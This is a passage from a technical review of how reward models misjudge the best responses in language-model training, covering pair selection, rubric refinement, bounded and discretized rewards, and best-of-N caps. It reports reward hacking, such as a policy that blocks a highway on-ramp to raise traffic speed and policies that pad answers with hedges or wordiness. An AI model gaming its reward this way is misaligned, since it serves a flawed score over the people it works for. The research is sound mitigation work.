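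Yet with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, the same Qwen pairs produced a higher average score on four benchmarks than any other method in the study. So data can be good for training a policy but bad for training a reward model.

*AIR* found that DPO can suffer from source-based shortcuts too. Each training pair contained one of the policy's own responses and one from another model. When either could be the preferred response, the trained policy averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average dropped to 23.4 when the policy's own response was always preferred and to 15.9 when it was always rejected. Part of the drop to 15.9 may be specific to DPO, which in that case keeps lowering the probability of the policy's own responses.

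Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs of the policy's own answers to medical questions and another on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so recognizing the source could not help the reward model. GPT-4.1 labeled both sets. The policy trained with the first reward model beat a reference model 26.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the policy trained with the second. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts, was 0.303, practically the same as with the policy's own answers alone.

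The researchers suspect that the Gemini responses taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to an AI judge. Poor coverage is at least as plausible an explanation for the fall to 22.4%. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, and two Gemini answers may not differ in the ways that matter when comparing two answers from a weaker policy. The number of comparisons may also have contributed, since each set covered only about 5,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that other groups have trained good reward models on stronger models' responses with up to 20 million samples.

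### Rubrics that separate the two best answers

Zhang and colleagues' own solution uses strong responses to improve rubrics, the lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria described earlier. A rubric gives credit only for what its criteria mention, so a stronger model's turns of phrase should not affect the score. The procedure for each prompt is as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric after seeing only the prompt.
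2. The current rubric is used to score a pool of responses from stronger models, and the two highest-scoring responses go forward.
3. GPT-4.1 reads these two responses and revises the rubric to capture the differences between them.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the revised rubric.

In one example, two responses to a medical question identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 found that only one called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. It added this as a criterion and made a few other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

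GPT-4.1 receives the two responses without a label for which is better. The pair makes a difference visible, and GPT-4.1 uses its own knowledge to judge whether that difference matters. The method can therefore bring out distinctions that GPT-4.1 can recognize but didn't produce from the prompt alone.

The table shows how often rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's direct judgment, and how the policies trained on those scores performed. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" pairs from 16 leading models. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, also judged by GPT-4.1.

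| Rubric | Accuracy on stronger model's responses | Accuracy on weaker model's responses | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
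| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Four great pairs raised accuracy by 8.9 points on the stronger model's responses and by 2.7 points on the weaker model's. This is the most direct evidence that a remedy can improve accuracy specifically on good responses. However, ties counted as errors, and extra criteria break ties. Breaking ties at random in 18% of the pairs would have raised accuracy by the same 8.9 points.

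The win rates make it unlikely that the new criteria were arbitrary, because a policy would gain little from satisfying arbitrary criteria. But GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the results, so any mistake it makes about good medical advice would affect both the rubrics and the judgments. The researchers used one model for the two tasks so that disagreement between models would not affect the comparison.

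The expert-written benchmarks provide a partial check. Between the first and last rows of the table, the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench and from 0.269 to 0.302 on a similar finance benchmark. However, simply training the policy to imitate the strong responses gave some of the same benefit. With responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gave a win rate of 35.9% on general prompts, higher than with the initial rubric and not far below the win rate with the best one.

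In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the initial rubric or a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with repeatedly refined, diverse rubrics also declined, but much later, so the refinement delayed overoptimization without preventing it.

Later work has found the same weakness in other rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that training on rubric rewards first raises and then lowers quality on tasks unlike the training tasks. In one medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original policy on 78.4%. The rubric rewarded completeness but did too little to penalize wordiness, factual drift and irrelevance. This is also a reason for caution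 about the HealthBench gains, since that benchmark itself uses rubrics.

*MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training based on the policy's own responses. This makes training with rubrics more like iterated online RLHF, because the revisions can address faults that appear only after optimization begins.

### Which pairs to label

Melikidze and colleagues used responses from their 30 models to test whether expensive labels are best used on pairs of top responses. A preliminary reward model estimated the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. Various methods then used these estimates to select one pair per prompt for an AI judge to label. They trained a new reward model on the selected pairs and, separately, trained a policy on them with DPO.

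| Pairs selected | Reward model's score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 55.2% |
| Two responses likely to be the best (DTS) | 51.4% | 52.9% |
| A likely best response and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 62.9% | 62.6% |

Both methods that concentrate on strong responses did worse than random selection. They did find strong responses, but the two in each pair were so close in quality that the labels were a weak and noisy signal. Selecting pairs with a large gap worked best, which fits the earlier calculation that fairly lopsided pairs give the most information about how much a feature matters.

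This is strong evidence against comparing *only* top responses, but weaker evidence about ordering them, which RewardBench 2 barely tests. A reward model trained on pairs of strong answers could be worse at spotting wrong answers but better at telling excellent answers from good ones. To find out, researchers would have to test both kinds of reward model on pairs of strong responses, with enough labels per pair to establish which response is better.

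AIR appears to suggest the opposite, since high-scoring pairs trained better policies than low-scoring pairs with similar margins. But AIR trained these policies with DPO, which raises the probability of the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones. Chosen responses of higher quality may therefore improve the policy even when the pairs don't help a model learn to rank good answers. The advantage was also much smaller in a more realistic comparison, where AIR already selected pairs with moderate margins. Adding a preference for high scores then raised the average benchmark result by only 1.4 points.

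AIR found that pairs whose scores differed by two or three points on a ten-level scale worked better than pairs that differed by one point (by 1.3 points on the benchmarks) or by four or more (by 5.4). Melikidze and colleagues got their best results with large gaps. Both studies started from the same 8-billion-parameter policy, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. The closest pairs were a poor choice in both.

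Unreliable labels are one reason. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 judge 512 of Anthropic's comparisons 12 times each, and sorted them by the gap between a reward model's two scores. GPT-4 agreed with the original human label 83% of the time in the fifth of comparisons with the largest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. Lin and colleagues recommend discarding pairs with small gaps, but that would also discard many pairs of excellent responses.

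*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for the opposite policy of labeling near-ties, because they are the most ambiguous pairs and so the most informative. The earlier calculation showed that this is true for measuring the gap between those particular responses, but not for learning features that apply to others. Near-ties are also less useful if raters often overlook what separates the two responses.

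Carefully selecting comparisons may not be worthwhile when the responses already come from the current policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly collected new comparisons during DPO, selecting pairs either at random or by looking for uncertain prompts and large predicted gaps. The second method did not consistently improve win rates, and it made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. It did protect one small, fragile model from occasional collapses in general ability. The experiments covered only one such selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

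### Lowering scores that are too high

Comparisons with a clear winner can also fix the most damaging kind of error, a bad response with a very high score. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to add to a flawed reward. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, compare its behavior with that of a fixed reference policy, and update the correction. If people prefer the reference policy's behavior even though it has the lower reward, the comparison exposes an error that the trained policy is exploiting.

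A wrong order like this has two possible fixes: raise the reward of the preferred behavior or lower the reward of the rejected one. The training objective favors the second. Besides the usual Bradley–Terry loss, it has two penalties:

- For pairs that the original reward ordered correctly, it penalizes any correction to either behavior.
- For pairs that the original reward ordered wrongly, it penalizes corrections to the preferred behavior only.

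The way to fit the data with the least penalty is then to leave most rewards alone and lower the rewards for whatever the policy has exploited. Both penalties shrink over time, so enough contrary evidence can outweigh them.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks. In one, the original reward was the average speed of traffic, and the policy learned to make self-driving cars block a highway on-ramp so that no one could merge. The others involved pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and watering tomatoes. With simulated preferences based on the true reward, the method matched or outperformed every alternative on all four tasks, usually with far fewer comparisons. Replacing its special objective with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss made the results worse and less stable. On the insulin task, the repaired policy eventually got worse again when training ran longer than it had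 during the repair process.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test language models, and their original rewards were written by hand. The natural equivalent for language models would be to compare an optimized policy's response with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. Such comparisons could expose fluent but false responses that the reward model scores too highly. They are much easier to judge than comparisons between two excellent answers, but for that reason they would do little to help a reward model rank excellent answers.

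### When raters cannot judge the best responses

More labels can compensate for raters who are merely unreliable. Even if raters choose the better of two responses only 52% of the time, about 2,500 labels are enough to detect their preference at two standard errors.

More labels make the reward model less accurate if raters consistently prefer the worse response, for example because it is longer or sounds more confident. Iterated collection could aggravate this. Each new policy learns from what raters liked in the previous round, so it may get better at producing mistakes that they miss. The raters then approve those mistakes, and the next reward model learns to score them highly.

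The experiments with gold models cannot reveal this failure. In Wolf and colleagues' study, the gold model supplied the labels and also defined true quality, so its labels could never favor the worse response. GPT-4.1 did both in the rubric experiments. The gains in both studies may therefore be larger than a developer would get with human raters who struggle to judge the best responses. Anthropic's controlled test used people, but the same kind of crowdworkers supplied the comparisons and judged the policies, so they could have missed the same faults both times.

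Rubrics can make judging easier by replacing one hard question with several simple ones. A rater with no medical training may be unable to choose between two diagnoses but can check whether a response recommends urgent imaging. Someone still has to know that imaging matters, so expertise is needed to write the criteria instead of to judge the responses. For some tasks, a test can replace opinion, such as checking whether a program produces the right output. If no rater, expert or test can tell which of two responses is better, more comparisons cannot train a reward model to rank them correctly, and a higher score for one is no reason to prefer it.

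## Can the highest scores be trusted less without losing the benefit of optimization?

If better comparisons are unavailable or too expensive, a developer can keep the reward model and reduce how much its highest scores count. Several methods do this, each based on a different assumption about where the errors are. If the highest scores are correct, most of these methods lose some of the improvement from optimization.

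### Flattening the top of the scale

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each score r with

u = log( 1 / (1 + exp(r_ref − r)) ),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt that is already good enough. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the response to the reference.

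The formula follows if the policy's goal is to write what the starting policy would write, given that the response is good. "Good" means that people would prefer it to the reference. By Bayes' rule, such a policy multiplies each response's starting probability by the probability that the response is good. KL-penalized training multiplies it by exp(score/β), so at β = 1 the two policies are the same if the score is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

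| Lead over the reference, in points | Probability that people prefer the response | Flattened score |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | −4.02 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.02 |

The flattened score changes almost one-for-one with the original score well below the reference but can rise only a little above it, so training concentrates on improving poor responses.

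Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and a second response 99.9%. With the original scores and β = 1, training raises the second response's probability relative to the first by a factor of 10. With flattened scores, the factor is 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09.

Flattening also limits the effect of a single inflated score. In the earlier example, a one-in-100,000 response that scored two points above all the others got almost all the probability at β = 0.1. If the others score at the reference, flattening reduces that response's probability to 0.3%.

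The reference must differ between prompts, because each prompt adds its own unknown constant to the scores. Wang and colleagues used the score of a stock refusal for harmlessness and an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores for helpfulness. Using zero for every prompt gave worse results than leaving the scores unchanged.

They trained small policies on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. At every KL divergence, policies trained on flattened scores beat the starting policy more often than those trained on the original scores. This was true whether the judge was a general language model or a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, though the larger reward model could share the smaller one's errors. The policies trained on flattened scores also wrote fewer lists and less often told users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, a habit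 Anthropic had seen in its over-optimized policies.

Flattening keeps the order of the scores, so it cannot change which response best-of-N selects with a single reward model. It can change the selection when a developer adds the scores from two reward models. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The two responses have the same total score before flattening, but the first has a higher total afterward.

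### What later work on bounded rewards found

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself as the reward instead of its logarithm. The probability stays between 0 and 1, whereas its logarithm has no lower limit. They compared several transformations by training a 2-billion-parameter policy with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The table shows how often an AI model preferred the trained policy to its starting point, corrected for length, after one pass through the training prompts.

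| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score standardized by its running average and spread | 0.03% |
| Log of the probability, with an 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Probability of beating the reference | 70.8% |

Simple rescaling did nearly as well as the best method, even though it doesn't flatten the highest scores. Both methods keep the reward within a range of one point, which makes the unchanged KL penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues also found that a tenfold stronger penalty on the original scores improved the win rate. Much of the benefit may therefore come from weaker optimization overall, though the shape of the curve also seems to matter. When they moved the curve's steep part three points higher, the policy learned slowly at first and still got worse later.

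Some of the damage that bounded rewards prevent has little to do with errors in the reward model. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and very large rewards make the critic unstable. Bounding the rewards helped less with GRPO, probably in part because GRPO has no critic and instead compares several responses to the same prompt. Another likely reason is that GRPO usually divides the differences in reward by their spread within the group, which stretches out the differences that bounding had flattened.

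Bounding the rewards did little to improve the best checkpoint of a training run. It mainly kept later checkpoints from getting worse, so the developer could stop training at almost any point after the reward leveled off. In a second set of experiments, one of the four policies, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not collapse when trained on the original scores, and it gained little from bounding them.

Flattening therefore assumes that scores near and below the reference are reliable and scores far above it are not. If the high scores are right, training pushes the policy only weakly from good responses to excellent ones. Lowering β restores some of that push, because flattening preserves the order of the scores.

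### Giving similar responses the same score

Flattening shrinks the differences between good responses, while discretization removes the small ones completely. Viswanathan and colleagues propose it as a remedy for low specificity, the tendency to give equally good responses different scores. For each group of responses to a prompt, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Score every response, then score it four more times with a random 2% of the reward model's units switched off. The spread of the four scores is the measure of uncertainty.
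2. For each pair of responses, treat the scores as independent and normally distributed, and calculate the probability that they differ by less than a fixed width.
3. Group the responses into levels so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair within a level.
4. Replace each score with the rank of its level.

For the two Skywork reward models, the width was 10 points and the threshold 80%. If the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the algorithm can group responses that are up to 8.3 points apart. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the limit falls to 5.8, and with 10 points the algorithm groups nothing. More uncertainty thus makes grouping less likely, whereas a method for ignoring unreliable differences should group more readily when uncertainty is higher. The grouping depends mostly on the fixed width, which the researchers chose using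 13 handwritten prompts.

Levels this wide give some correct answers the same score as wrong ones. On the prompts with several correct answers, discretizing Skywork V1's scores raised specificity from 42% to 53%, but it lowered the share of prompts on which every correct answer scored above every wrong one from 99% to 75%. For GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79%, and that share fell from 83% to 35%.

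The algorithm doesn't fully fix the Wimbledon example either. Djokovic and Farah are 18 points apart, so they stay on different levels. Farah would probably share a level with Jack Sock, the wrong answer that scored half a point higher than he did.

Even so, discretization helped in training. In a controlled test, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models from comparisons that mostly rewarded following instructions, while the rest rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". When hedging made up 20% of the comparisons, a policy trained on the original scores got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. Discretizing the scores largely prevented this. Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well when hedging made up 10% of the comparisons but failed badly at 20%.

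They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of four public reward models at two strengths of KL penalty and tested it on three benchmarks, which gave 24 comparisons. Discretized scores did better by more than one standard deviation in ten comparisons, and the other 14 showed no clear difference.

That standard is loose because each setting had only three runs. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, average accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% after discretization, but this counts as no clear difference because the runs varied so much. In one of them, the policy answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. Some of the gains also only reduced the harm from training. With GRM and the weaker penalty, discretization raised accuracy from 39.5% to 45.9%, but the policy had scored 47.2% before any training.

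Discretization adds about 15% to training time. It also removes small differences in score, which is a larger drawback when those differences are real. If all the responses in a group fall on one level, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if some responses are better than others.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

A response may score highly because it is excellent or because it is unlike anything the reward model learned to judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a way to lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses from the policy. Its predictions are poor for unusual responses, so the size of its error is a measure of unfamiliarity. Best-of-N then selects the response with the highest value of

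score − λ · (prediction error)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This can change the order of the responses, which flattening cannot.

The researchers trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tested it on two other benchmarks as well. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selected by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
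|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the fall on GSM8K. But picking the most familiar answer regardless of score beat the reward model on all three benchmarks, and beat the combination of score and penalty on two. The reward model's scores were evidently a poor guide to answer quality on these tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much the penalty would help a good reward model. On the two benchmarks with very low accuracy, the penalty may also have worked partly by removing rambling or badly formatted answers.

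Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was higher when the small network learned to predict the reward model's own representation than when it learned to predict the output of a random network. At the same penalty strength, it was 81.0% compared with 74.9%.

The method assumes that errors are largest on unfamiliar responses, which was true of the simulated robots. However, the network is trained on the policy's responses, not the reward model's training data, so it measures how unusual a response is for this policy. An exceptionally good answer is also unusual, so the penalty may rank it below a typical one. A common fault in the policy's responses, such as a confident falsehood, gets no penalty.

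In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed a different kind of pessimism that restrains selection as a whole instead of judging how familiar each response is. Their method replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes the resulting rule as selecting each response with a probability proportional to its score on a scale from 0 to 1.

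If the scores are spread evenly, this rule weights responses the same way as best-of-2, however many responses the policy draws. With a perfect reward model and quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average quality is 0.67, compared with 0.985 for best-of-64. That would explain why Hsu and colleagues found that the rule's accuracy soon stopped improving as N grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* also criticizes the method as too conservative.

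The criticism may be partly unfair. The exact solution with a χ² penalty subtracts a threshold from each score before weighting it. As the penalty weakens, the threshold rises and selection concentrates on the best-scored responses. The proportional rule has no threshold, so it is more cautious than the penalty requires.

### Adapting to each prompt's scores

The method that Hsu and colleagues propose, Best-of-Tails, varies the amount of caution from prompt to prompt. It samples one of the N responses, giving a response with score r the weight

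[1 + (a − 1) · r/β]^(1/(a − 1)).

As a approaches 1, this becomes exp(r/β), and at a = 2 it is linear in r. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 outweighs one that scores 0 by about 22,000 to 1 when a is close to 1. The ratio is 36 to 1 at a = 1.5 and 11 to 1 at a = 2.

To choose a, the method uses roughly the √N highest scores for the prompt to estimate an index t of how closely scores cluster near the maximum. The share of responses scoring within a distance d of the maximum is about d^(1/t), so about 1% score within 0.1 of it when t = 0.5, and about 46% do when t = 3. The method then sets a = 1 + t/(t + t₀), where t₀ is normally the median t across prompts. This makes it more cautious when many responses score near the maximum than when few do.

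The researchers call a crowded top "heavy-tailed", but they mean the scores themselves and not the reward model's errors.

In tests on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with N up to 1,024, the method was generally more accurate than the proportional rule and avoided the decline seen in best-of-N at large N. It needs a fairly large sample because the estimate of t is noisy below about 50 responses.

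The weak point of Best-of-Tails is its assumption that crowding shows when high scores are unreliable. Scores may also crowd near the top because the prompt is easy and most of the responses are good. Gui and colleagues tried to use the spread of the top scores, without any labels, to predict where a reward model would fail, and did no better than chance. They used a different measure of spread and did not test Best-of-Tails, but the difficulty is general, because the distribution of scores doesn't show which high-scoring responses are bad.

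Setting t₀ to the median also gives about half of the prompts an a above 1.5, however good the reward model is. If its scores are right, that caution is unnecessary, though the resulting loss should be modest on the most crowded prompts, where many responses are close to the best.

### A cap on N from labeled responses

Labels can show whether the top-scored responses are better. Gui and colleagues used them to cap N on the public benchmark of checkable answers, where each prompt has 32 responses. For each combination of task and reward model, they split the prompts in half. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scored responses were correct less often than all 32 on average. If so, they capped N at whichever of eight values between 1 and 32 gave the most correct answers. Otherwise they left N at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated.

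The cap raised correctness by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six failing combinations, all in programming, and by 0.85 points across all 65 combinations. In four of those six, the gain came from not using the reward model at all.

The labels seem to matter more than the particular rule. A softer form of selection, which sometimes picks a lower-ranked response, gained 9.2 points on the same six cases when the researchers used the labels to set its strength.

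This approach assumes the least about where the errors lie, because it checks for them. If the top scores are right, the check will usually leave N unchanged, and the developer loses only the cost of labeling about 8,000 responses for each half of a task. Tests can label programs cheaply, but 8,000 human judgments of open-ended answers are expensive. Each new policy also needs a new check, because the same reward model can fail on one policy's programs and do well on another's.

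For a trained policy, stopping training early is the equivalent of a cap. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping when the bounded reward levels off, which requires no labels, and in their experiments the win rate was still high at that point. But the bounded reward levels off when the reward model scores the policy's responses far above the reference. If the model's errors are bad enough, quality could start falling before then.

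### When to discard differences between good responses

Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that ordering the best responses correctly is nearly all that matters at the optimum. Discretization discards small differences between good responses, but this is compatible with the theorem because discretization is meant for differences that the reward model gets wrong.

In the earlier example of a reward model that reverses the order of the best tenth of responses, giving that tenth the same score and choosing from it at random would raise quality by 0.05 at very large N. If the order had been right, this would lower quality by 0.05, and if the order had been random, it would make no difference.

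The case for merging the highest scores is stronger in training than in best-of-N sampling. When a reward model's ranking of answers is unrelated to their quality, it is rarely random, since the model may consistently favor the longer or more hedged of two equally good answers. If it favors hedging, best-of-N can only pick the most hedged answer among those the policy already writes, but training teaches the policy to hedge more, until the hedging makes the answers worse.

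Discretization could also slow training, since Razin and colleagues showed that policies learn slowly when scores vary little. Viswanathan and colleagues respond that variation between better and worse responses helps the policy learn, while variation between equally good ones leads it to learn something irrelevant. Early in training, a group of responses usually includes both good and bad ones, so coarse levels preserve most of the useful variation. Later, when nearly all the responses are good, the same levels may erase the only differences left to learn from.

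A developer can test whether those differences are worth keeping by having people compare pairs of responses from the same level. If people prefer the higher-scored response about half the time, the developer can discard the difference. If they prefer it 55% of the time or more, the order contains information and the levels should be narrower. Telling 55% from 50% at two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons. If people prefer the lower-scored response, merging limits the damage, but the reward model needs new comparisons.

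None of these methods removes a bad response that scores far above all the others. Flattening limits how much training can raise its probability, but best-of-N still selects it, and discretization puts it in the top level by itself. A penalty for unfamiliarity can lower its score if the policy rarely writes such responses. If the policy writes them often, someone has to recognize the fault and label it.
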